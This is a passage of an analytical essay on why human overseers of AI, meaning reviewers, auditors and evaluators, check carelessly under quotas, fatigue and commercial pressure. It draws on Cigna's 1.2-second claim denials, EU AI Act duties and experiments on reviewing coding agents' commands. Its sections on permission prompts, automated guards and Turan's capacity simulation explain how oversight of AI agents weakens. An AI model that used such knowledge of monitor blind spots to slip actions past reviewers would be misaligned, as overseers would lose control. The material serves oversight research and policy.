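# Incentive distortions in human oversight of AI: time pressure, commercial interests and the capture of auditors

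## Who checks AI systems and what they stand to gain or lose

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to check what an AI system does and correct it when it goes wrong. They may check single decisions, such as a refused loan, or whole systems before and after a company releases them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) calls human oversight a "notorious centerpiece" of ethical guidelines and legislation on AI. How well it works depends on the checkers' skill and tools, and on what they gain or lose by doing the job properly. An incentive distortion arises when checkers save time, make more money or improve their standing with an employer by checking less carefully or reporting less fully than the job requires.

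A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, in evidence reproduced on openparliament.ca, described organisations that have a person look at an algorithm's decision for three to five seconds and then present the result as a human decision. The witness called this "quasi-automation" and said that organisations do it to escape legal and human rights rules. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, quotes EU guidelines under which routinely applying machine-generated profiles does not count as human involvement if the person has no actual influence on the result. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warned in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a human does not in itself produce better outcomes.

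### The overseers

The person with the three seconds is a reviewer, who checks individual AI outputs before or as they take effect. Safety staff at AI companies test models that their employers want to sell. Auditors are outside people or firms who check a company or a system against stated criteria and issue an opinion. Evaluators also come from outside and test AI models or a developer's safety practices, usually without a fixed legal standard. All of them depend on someone else. Reviewers depend on supervisors who count finished cases, safety staff depend on their employers, auditors are very often paid by the company they audit, and evaluators need the developer to give them access.

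Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute distinguishes two degrees of oversight in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023). First-degree overseers can affect the original decision. Examples are a doctor who receives a treatment suggestion from an AI system before deciding what to prescribe, and a content moderator at Meta who judges a post that the company's software has passed on for review. Second-degree overseers can only correct a decision after it has been made. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Facebook and Instagram, did this in 2022 when it restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that the company's partly automated system had removed.

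Laux concedes that people who build AI systems don't fit neatly into this scheme. For example, the person who sets the fraud score at which a bank's software rejects a card payment affects every later rejection without reviewing any of them. Laux would decide case by case whether such work counts as oversight. Safety staff and evaluators are also hard to classify, because they test whole models and Laux built the scheme around individual decisions. A safety team that can change a model before release looks like a first-degree overseer, while an evaluator who publishes findings after the launch looks like a second-degree one. An evaluator who tests the model before release but has no say over whether it is released falls somewhere between the two.

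Laux then combines the two degrees with two ways overseers fail, lack of competence and wrong incentives, and labels each of the four combinations with a letter. The examples in the table below come from elsewhere in the same article.

| | First-degree oversight | Second-degree oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of competence | A: a doctor who knows medicine but not how to work with a medical AI system | B: an auditor of a hospital's AI system without the statistics to detect biased recommendations |
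| Wrong incentives | C: a reviewer with no time to form a judgement independent of the AI's | D: an auditor who wants the developer's next commission |

Laux's list of wrong incentives covers too little time, tiredness and boredom, financial or commercial interests, and auditors' wish for repeat commissions. That wish can draw auditors towards the industry's view, and Laux suggests rotating them. The one-paragraph list mixes incentives with other things. A wish for repeat business is an incentive in the ordinary sense, but boredom is a state of mind, and lack of time is a constraint that someone else usually imposes, so the incentive to look for may be the manager's rather than the reviewer's. Laux does not measure how much each item matters, and says that the effect of outside incentives and inner motivation on overseers needs further research.

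### Why careful checking may not pay

Human oversight of AI involves what economists call a principal-agent problem. A principal wants a job done, an agent has to put in the effort to do it well, and the principal cannot easily observe how hard the agent tried. In AI oversight, the public is the principal and wants errors found. The overseer is the agent, and doing the job well takes attention, extra time and sometimes a quarrel with a manager. The public cannot easily tell whether an overseer was careful, because most of what overseers approve would have been fine anyway, so careful and careless approvals look much the same.

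A hypothetical example shows how much a reviewer's interests can differ from those of the person affected by an AI decision. Suppose that one AI decision in 200 is wrong, that a careful check takes ten minutes and always catches the error, and that a supervisor traces one missed error in 20 to the reviewer. Suppose also that a reviewer who is caught loses the equivalent of a day's pay, or eight hours of work. The reviewer's expected loss from skipping the check is then eight hours divided by 4,000, or about seven seconds of work, so spending ten minutes on it is not worthwhile for the reviewer. The person affected loses a month's wages, or about 160 hours of work, if the error stands. For that person, the check is worth an average of 160 hours divided by 200, or 48 minutes of work.

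In general, a reviewer who thinks only of personal cost looks carefully when

*q* × *t* × *L* > *c*

where *q* is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, *t* the chance that someone traces a missed error to the reviewer, *L* the reviewer's loss if that happens, and *c* the cost of looking. The public wants the look whenever *q* × *H* > *c*, with *H* for the harm that the error does. The trouble lies in the distance between *t* × *L* and *H*. Real reviewers also care about getting things right, which narrows it, and nobody should read the sum as a prediction about a particular office. Nor is every skipped check a failure. If the AI errs once in 2,000 cases instead of once in 200, the careful look is worth less than five minutes even to the public, and checking a sample would make more sense than checking everything.

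Reviewers usually work for the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI, rather than for the public, and the deployer has its own aims. CNIL's *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024), from the French data protection authority, lists a lighter human workload and, in principle, lower staff costs among the benefits of decision-support software. Careful review takes up time that the software was supposed to save. A deployer can therefore want a human check for legal or public reasons but also want it to be quick.

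### Three failures behind one approval

Laux and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier use a hiring example to show why an outsider has trouble telling what went wrong. An AI system picks candidates for interview, and its developer has set a fairness threshold under which any minority group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply. The system invites four men and three women, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which is below the threshold. The human overseer approves the list anyway.

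The log shows the same approval in three possible cases. The overseer may have been unable to see the problem because nobody displayed the selection rates or explained what they meant. CNIL describes this situation in general terms, where software delivers quick estimates without objective elements that would help a person assess them. Or the rates may have been one click away, and the overseer did not look, with forty more lists due by noon. Or the overseer might have seen the rates but said nothing, remembering how the head of department had reacted to the last objection.

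Overseers may fail to see an error, fail to look for one, or see it and keep quiet, and these failures need different remedies. Better displays and training help someone who cannot see the error, but not someone with three seconds per case. More time, or a real chance that somebody notices a careless approval, may get an overseer to look. Someone who sees the error and keeps quiet needs protection from anyone who would resent the report. Incentives drive the failures to look and to speak. They also contribute to the failure to see, since a deployer that gains nothing from found errors has little reason to pay for training. An overseer who reports nothing may also have considered the numbers and honestly concluded that the selection was fair, a possibility that Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) take seriously in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. That conclusion is not absurd when the split is four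 invitations to three. Where people disagree about the right answer, an outsider cannot be sure that there was an error to report.

People often rely too much on a machine's output, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. It is much older than current AI, and researchers have documented it in aviation, among other fields. Laux and Ruschemeier report that the literature treats it mainly as a problem of attention, and the causes they list include tiredness, poor interface design, heavy workload, complex tasks and the degree of accountability for the outcome. Employers control several of these, so an apparent flaw in the reviewer's thinking may partly be a response to working conditions. A course on cognitive bias would then treat the wrong cause.

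People do not always over-rely on AI. Laux also cites experiments on algorithm aversion, in which people preferred human forecasts to those of an algorithm that had proved more accurate. In Laux's view, no general estimate of how reliable human overseers are is currently available, and each use of AI needs its own test. Proving automation bias after the fact is even harder. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, a single decision will rarely settle whether it occurred, though experts could examine the time stamps of many decisions for signs of inattention. Time stamps would reveal an approval made in three seconds, but not that an overseer looked for ten minutes, found the error and kept quiet.

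### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include safety components of regulated products (Annex I) and systems used in sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings (Annex III). Human involvement does not change a system's classification under the European Commission's draft guidelines, according to *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox.

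Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers (the Act's word for developers) to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system with a button or similar control. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only psychological bias the Act names. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

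Under Article 26, also on the European Commission's site, deployers have their own duty to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article's next paragraph leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and activities to carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated.

As of December 2026, neither duty applies. Under the original timetable, every rule in the Act would have applied by August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I because, according to its preamble, technical standards and national authorities' preparations were late. Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly,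 but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation also softened a general duty to train staff, so companies now only have to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

Both articles mostly address the upper row of Laux's table. Competence and training concern what overseers know, and authority concerns what they may do. Neither article mentions pay, case quotas, time per decision, or what happens to a reviewer whose manager thinks they override the system too often. Laux and Ruschemeier find a mismatch, because the Act expressly obliges providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, while deployers control the workload and working environment that help cause it. The text can be read more broadly. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that deployers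 must also enable awareness of the bias, as far as they control its causes, and "necessary support" could include enough time per case. A deployer with a tight budget would reply that it is free to organise its own resources. No court has had to choose between these readings, because the duties do not yet apply.

Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), a law firm's digest of a paper published that year by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), includes the advice that operators should be able to act independently "without fear of repercussions". This addresses overseers who notice a problem but don't report it. The law firm DLA Piper, commenting on a later EDPS checklist, describes governance documents that keep a person "in the loop" while the real workflow gives that person limited time. Preparations inside companies look weaker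 than the guidance. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked about Article 26 point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

Some of the gap could close before the duties apply. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, which could specify how much time counts as support. European standards bodies are also drafting a standard on human oversight, which DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists as a project. The standard is intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Under the Act, these are mostly providers, whereas the deployer sets the reviewer's quota.

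## How volume and time limits weaken human review

A reviewer's daily quota usually results from a staffing decision. A deployer saves wages by hiring fewer reviewers, and it bears only part of the harm from the errors they miss, through appeals, lawsuits and lost customers.

### From the quota to the missed error

Suppose a reviewer has a seven-hour day to check 400 AI decisions, which allows 63 seconds for each. If a proper check takes four minutes, the reviewer can properly check only 105 of them. If the AI is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, eight of the 400 decisions are wrong.

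The reviewer could glance at all 400 cases. If a glance catches one error in ten, that finds 0.8 of the day's eight errors on average. The reviewer could instead check 105 random cases properly and let the other 295 through unread. Those 105 cases contain 2.1 errors on average, and a proper check that catches 80 per cent of errors would find about 1.7. Sampling catches about twice as many errors as glancing in this example, though more than six of the eight get through either way.

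Glancing at every case is better than sampling if a glance catches more than 21 per cent of errors. That is plausible where errors are obvious, such as a letter addressed to the wrong person. Sampling works better if the reviewer has some idea where the errors are. If half of the errors were among the 105 cases chosen, the reviewer would find 3.2 errors.

A deployer may prefer that a reviewer glance at every decision rather than check a sample, even when glancing catches fewer errors, because sampling leaves 295 of the day's 400 decisions without a person's approval. If a law or contract requires a person to decide every case, one overloaded reviewer can meet that requirement on paper only by glancing.

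Checking all 400 cases properly would take almost 27 hours, so the deployer would need nearly four reviewers instead of one. They would catch 6.4 errors a day, compared with 0.8 for one reviewer who only glances at each case. Each additional error caught would cost about three and a half hours of a reviewer's pay. Someone who loses a month's wages because of a missed error loses far more than that, but the extra checking makes financial sense for the deployer only if an average missed error costs the deployer more than those three and a half hours of pay.

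### Cigna's bulk denials

The best-documented case of very fast review comes from the US health insurer Cigna. Its PxDx software (short for "procedure to diagnosis") checks each billed treatment against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If they don't match, a doctor employed by Cigna signs a denial. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

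In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported on internal Cigna records from the previous year. Over two months, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment through PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..." The denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time, but would have taken 20,000 hours at four minutes per case.

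Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small bills than to review them. Bulk denials removed most of that cost. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. In a presentation, the company estimated that this would add more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs, and acknowledged that it would "create a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. In another document the company estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal against a PxDx denial, so it could expect few wrong denials to be challenged. Its doctors received monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

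Cigna (2023) complained of "media misrepresentations" and described PxDx as a way to speed up payments to doctors. In a longer reply, Cigna says that the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks. Patients have already had the treatment by the time Cigna checks the claim, and those who used an in-network provider should not receive a bill if Cigna refuses to pay. Providers can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Cigna says that the savings go to its clients, such as employers, and that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims. It also denies that the process involves algorithms or AI.

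*Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, in the trade publication Becker's, reports that Cigna also says a physician reviews each unmatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time. This may fit with an average of 1.2 seconds per claim if the doctor only has to confirm that two codes don't match, but software can do that without a doctor. It is not enough time to judge whether a particular patient needed the test.

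One patient in ProPublica's report, himself a doctor, had a $350 blood test that revealed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and on appeal a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Neither ProPublica's figures nor Cigna's show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. A congressional letter to Cigna, also reported by ProPublica, cited an overturn rate of about 80 per cent, but for denials of approval before treatment, which go through a different process.

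Speed targets also affected Cigna doctors who did open the files. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, report that Debby Day, who had worked for the company for nearly 15 years, found wrong names, body parts and diseases in files that nurses had prepared. In one case, a newborn needed an epilepsy evaluation and the nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Day corrected the file, which would otherwise almost certainly have led to a denial. Day says that managers did not want to hear about such mistakes and warned her in 2020 that Cigna might fire her if she did not work faster. Nurses rather than machines prepared these files, but a reviewer of AI decisions with the same target would face the same choice between fixing a file and meeting the target.

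Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) narrowed the case. The court found that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx. It also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

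The court did let other plaintiffs pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to run the plans according to their terms. Under the plans, a medical director was to decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors used PxDx and therefore made the decisions. The court replied that the plans' plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request, as the plaintiffs alleged, could not even oversee the algorithm. At that stage a court has to assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm.

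The case has not yet gone to trial, which an earlier order set for November 2027. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the two sides reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that they were sharing witness interviews with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. They proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of a wider class of patients.

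### Tired, bored and hurried reviewers

Most reviewers have more than 1.2 seconds per case, but a heavy caseload can still make them miss errors they are able to recognise. Attention declines over a long session, people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and they rely more on advice when they have little time. These effects often occur together but call for different measures. For example, a break may restore attention, but it does not make errors more frequent.

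The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the decline of attention in the 1940s, after radar operators began to miss signals on long watches. He had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed roughly a sixth of these double jumps in the first half-hour and roughly a quarter in the second.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people review an AI agent's commands. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it shows a permission prompt and waits for the user to approve a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew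 they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

That drop may not be due to tiredness alone. Someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has learned that the agent's commands are usually harmless. Anthropic does not say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random. If it was not, people who click quickly may have been overrepresented among those who had already seen 50 prompts. About 83 per cent of testers missed the command even early on, when fatigue can hardly have been the main reason. The testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, though knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful.

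In a classic 2005 experiment on searching for rare targets, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but about 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything tend to give up each search sooner.

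If reviewers of AI decisions behave in the same way, they will catch a smaller share of errors as the AI system improves. Suppose an AI system makes eight errors a day and its reviewer catches 80 per cent of them, leaving 1.6 undetected. The developer then halves the error rate, and the reviewer, who now sees fewer errors, catches only 60 per cent. That still leaves 1.6 undetected errors a day, so the people affected are no better off. These numbers are invented, and the real loss of vigilance could be much smaller.

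The rarity of dangerous commands probably contributed to the misses in Anthropic's experiment too, since each tester saw only one. The experiment had no comparison group that saw them often, so the size of the effect is unknown. It is also hard to tell an involuntary lapse from a deliberate decision to save effort, and saving effort can be sensible when errors are rare.

Time pressure can weaken review even when the reviewer is fresh and errors are common. In experiments published in 2022, Charvi Rastogi and colleagues varied the time people had to predict students' results while seeing an AI system's prediction. People with more time were better at departing from that prediction when it was wrong. In a 2024 study with logic puzzles, Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues found that the effect of time pressure depended on the kind of AI assistance and on how prone a person was to over-rely on AI.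 Both studies used short tasks, and the effect of a full day under a manager's quota could be larger or smaller.

Relying on the AI can also be a reasonable response to a short deadline. If the AI is right in 98 per cent of cases and the reviewer has ten seconds, the reviewer's own judgement may well be less accurate. But a reviewer who follows the AI for this reason corrects almost none of its errors, and whoever set the time limit is responsible for that.

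### Permission prompts for coding agents

Coding agents have made this kind of review routine for software developers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people get so used to clicking "approve" that they stop paying close attention.

According to Anthropic's 2026 figures, users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That alone does not prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent if only one command in a hundred were dangerous. The figure looks more worrying next to the testers' 13.6 per cent detection rate and the 39 per cent of plans that users reject when the agent shows them a plan for a whole task. A user who accepts a bad plan will probably notice soon and have to redo the work, while carelessly approving a single command usually has no consequences. Incentives may therefore explain part of the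 difference, although plans may also deserve rejection more often.

Many users avoid permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without their approval. Most of these rules were so broad that they allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These users reduce their own reviewing workload because each prompt interrupts the work they are trying to finish, even though nobody directly imposes a quota on them.

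Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) emphasise in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user of an agent has to complete a task while also judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate, safe and appropriate. To judge the steps, the user would have to follow the agent's reasoning, choice of tools and changes of plan, which the agent generates faster than a person can meaningfully review. Systems with several agents make this harder. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures of such systems.

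Anthropic responded by replacing most of the prompts with an automated check, which it calls auto mode. The check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands from the experiment. It stopped 800 that testers had approved and let through six that testers had stopped. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual subscribers and small teams, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

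The company has a commercial interest in this result, because its agent can work for longer without interruptions. Among its business customers, users of auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. The experiment compares the automated check with people who must approve a long stream of mostly harmless commands, so it does not show how well people would do if they saw only the few that looked risky.

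### When more review makes things worse

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to explore how many of an agent's actions a person should see. In the simulation, a program called a guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead automatically, and a human reviewer sees the rest. The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, the capacity, and then gets worse with each further one. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

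*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

where *n* is the number of reviews so far and *C* the capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action among the first 25 reviews. At the 35th review the chance is down to 80 per cent, and from the 65th onwards it stays at 20 per cent.

Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many chosen because they are hard to judge. Of the 125, 83 were dangerous, meaning they needed a person's approval or should not happen at all. A language model supplied most of the risk scores. Turan then varied the threshold to find the share of actions that the guard should send to the reviewer.

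| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at the best share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer was worse than sending about two-thirds of them. The lowest-scoring actions are mostly harmless, but reviewing each one uses up attention, so the reviewer is more tired when a dangerous one arrives. If the guard sends too few actions, however, dangerous ones go ahead without review.

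This is a simulation, and Turan stresses that its result follows from the assumed decline in reliability and that a study of real reviewers would have to establish how reliability actually falls. The model gives the reviewer no breaks to recover. It also starts with a perfect reviewer, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands from the beginning. Turan's own classification of actions as dangerous is also open to dispute. When a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

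The result also requires a guard that can somewhat distinguish risky actions from harmless ones. If its scores were no better than chance, more review would always help in this model, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five. A deployer therefore can't cite the simulation as a reason to cut reviews unless it has tested how well its own guard selects actions for review.

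Capacity made at least as much difference as selection. With a capacity of 25, moving from full review to the best threshold reduced the share of dangerous actions that got through from 57 to 42 per cent. Doubling the capacity reduced it further, to 22 per cent. Adding a second reviewer to provide that capacity would mean paying another salary, while changing the threshold costs the deployer almost nothing.

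## Why reviewers go along with the system they check

A rested reviewer with enough time and no quota may still approve whatever the AI proposes, because most checks find nothing and a reviewer who does find an error may have to defend the override to a manager who would rather not hear about it.

### When a careful check pays the reviewer

The simplest version of the reviewer's calculation compares the cost of looking with the expected penalty for a missed error. It assumes that a check always finds the error and that overriding the AI costs nothing. Without those two assumptions, a careful check pays a self-interested reviewer if

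*p* × *q* × (*d* × *L* − *k*) > *c*

where *L* is again the reviewer's penalty and *c* the cost of checking. The AI's error rate is now *p*, and *d* is the chance that someone traces a missed error to the reviewer. The additions are *q*, which now stands for the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, and *k*, the cost of an override. The bracket contains what the reviewer gains by catching an error, which is an expected penalty avoided minus the trouble of overriding. The reviewer gets that gain only if the AI has made an error and the check finds it.

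Suppose that the AI is wrong in 2 per cent of cases (*p* = 0.02), a check finds 80 per cent of errors (*q* = 0.8) and one missed error in ten is traced to the reviewer (*d* = 0.1). A check takes two minutes, justifying an override takes ten, and the penalty for a traced error is equivalent to 500 minutes of work, slightly more than a working day. Catching an error then saves the reviewer an average of 0.1 × 500 − 10 = 40 minutes. A check catches an error in only 1.6 per cent of cases, so it saves 0.64 minutes on average, less than the two minutes it takes, and the reviewer does not check. Checking would be worthwhile only if more than about 27 per cent of missed errors were traced to the reviewer (*d* > 0.27).

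In this example, the burden of overriding, *k*, has little effect on whether the reviewer looks. Even if *k* were zero, a check would save only 0.8 minutes. But *k* also affects whether the reviewer reports an error after seeing it. Once *k* exceeds the expected penalty of 50 minutes, the reviewer is better off keeping quiet about even an obvious error, and extra time for each case would not change that.

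Reviewers have less reason to check a more accurate AI. If the error rate falls from 2 to 1 per cent, the average saving from a check falls from 0.64 to 0.32 minutes, and checking is worthwhile for the reviewer only if *d* exceeds 0.52. The people affected by the decisions can end up worse off. Suppose *d* is 0.3, so that a check saves 2.24 minutes on average and the reviewer checks. Of 1,000 decisions, 20 are wrong and four of those errors get through. If the developer then halves the error rate, a check saves only 1.12 minutes, so the reviewer stops checking and all ten remaining errors get through. This effect is separate from people's tendency to miss rare targets even when they are looking for them.

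With the original numbers, a conscientious reviewer would still check every case if sparing a stranger a wrong decision felt worth more than 85 minutes of the reviewer's own time. Many nurses and social workers would probably feel that way. An employer who relies on their conscientiousness gets careful work that the job does not reward.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua built a similar model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* and tested it on professional recruiters. In the model, a recruiter sees an AI's assessment of a candidate and can either follow it or investigate, at a cost *C*, to find out the truth. The recruiter investigates only if the chance that the candidate is good lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. A more precise AI leaves fewer candidates in that range, so the recruiter investigates less often.

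The combined accuracy of recruiter and AI is therefore U-shaped. It is perfect with a useless AI, because the recruiter investigates everyone, and perfect with a flawless AI, but lower in between. This assumes that investigating always reveals the truth, and Dell'Acqua accepts that a more realistic version would give a J-shaped curve. The recruiter in the model is quite sensible and never follows advice that has more than a *C* chance of being wrong. But *C* measures the recruiter's effort, and the employer or a rejected candidate may care much more about the mistake.

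Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through a freelancing platform and paid them about $40 an hour on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter assessed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had constructed the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so the right answers were known. One group worked without AI. The others received AI recommendations that were right about 75 per cent, about 85 per cent or 100 per cent of the time, and were told how accurate their AI was. The first 12 applications were for practice. The estimates in the table cover the other 32 and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

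| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But they did not click on significantly more parts of the application, Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort.

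The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters did better with the weaker AI, but the gap in correct decisions is only one percentage point and could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.52). The result looks stronger on a ten-point scale that also accounts for the recruiters' confidence, where it is borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06).

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the better AI would have scored 85 per cent by itself, so the recruiters who used it made its results worse by overriding it too often. The estimates in the table suggest that these recruiters overrode about 26 recommendations in every 100 and made about 11 fewer correct decisions than the AI would have made alone. Roughly 18 of the overrides therefore replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and eight corrected an error. The same calculation for the weaker AI implies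 that recruiters caught nearly all of its 25 errors per 100 applications. That is surprisingly good for people who were right only 72 per cent of the time on their own, which is a reason for caution about the override figures.

Collins also notes that the two groups read different descriptions. The better AI was described as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as performing "well" and making "some". The wording could have influenced the recruiters as much as the percentages did. Collins expects a repeat of the experiment to reproduce the effect on time, but not the effect on accuracy.

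The experiment tests only part of the effort formula. Every wrong decision in the main part could reduce the bonus, so *d* was effectively 1, and recruiters didn't have to justify overrides. Even so, they spent less time on applications when their AI was better. A $20 bonus over 32 applications is about 60 cents per application, or less than a minute's pay. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might keep people more attentive.

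### Who has the last word

A reviewer also has less reason to look if someone else makes the final decision. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a company that can give the right to decide to either a person or an AI. The AI finds the best option for the company with probability *E*, at no extra cost. The person finds an option with probability *e*, and a higher *e* takes more effort. The one without the right to decide can still recommend an option, which takes effect if the decider has found nothing.

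If the AI decides, the person's effort matters only when the AI finds nothing. If the person decides, effort matters more, because finding an option means not having to settle for the AI's. Let *β* be the value to the person of the AI's option, as a share of the value of the person's own favourite. With a simple cost of effort (*e*²/2, where the favourite option is worth 1), the person does best by choosing

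*e* = 1 − *E* if the AI decides, and

*e* = 1 − *β* × *E* if the person decides.

For example, if *E* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5, effort is 0.4 when the AI decides and 0.7 when the person does. A better AI lowers effort in both cases.

The company has to weigh this extra effort against the risk that the person wants something else. If the person's favourite option is worth 90 per cent as much to the company as its own favourite, the company gets 0.81 on average when the person decides and 0.74 when the AI decides. If it is worth only 70 per cent as much, the figures are 0.67 and 0.71, so the company should let the AI decide. In the 90 per cent case, the company would do even better without any AI, because a person working alone would make the maximum effort and deliver 0.9.

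That last result depends on effort being a small burden, but it illustrates a general conclusion of the paper, that a company may prefer a weaker AI than it could have. Athey and colleagues describe an "antagonistic" AI, biased towards options the person dislikes so that they work harder to avoid them. Such an AI would be hard to defend in a benefits office or a hospital, because its bad recommendations would harm someone whenever the reviewer failed to check them. Dell'Acqua's results on accuracy are too weak to justify using such an AI.

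The person in this model has a stake in the result. A driver choosing a route cares where the truck goes, but a reviewer of insurance claims may gain nothing from a correct decision, and the right to decide does not motivate someone who is indifferent to the outcome. Reviewers also lack that right in practice if a manager regularly reverses their overrides or punishes them for overriding the system.

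### naviHealth's target for length of stay

The company naviHealth manages care after hospital treatment for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to the public health insurance for older Americans. Its nH Predict algorithm predicts how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home by comparing them with six million earlier patients. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020.

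In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT investigated naviHealth in articles republished on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. Case managers at naviHealth ran the algorithm, gathered the medical records and either asked for a longer stay or recommended ending payment. A company doctor then made the final decision. According to internal documents, naviHealth's 2022 target for case managers was to keep stays within 3 per cent of the days the algorithm predicted, and its 2023 target was less than 1 per cent.

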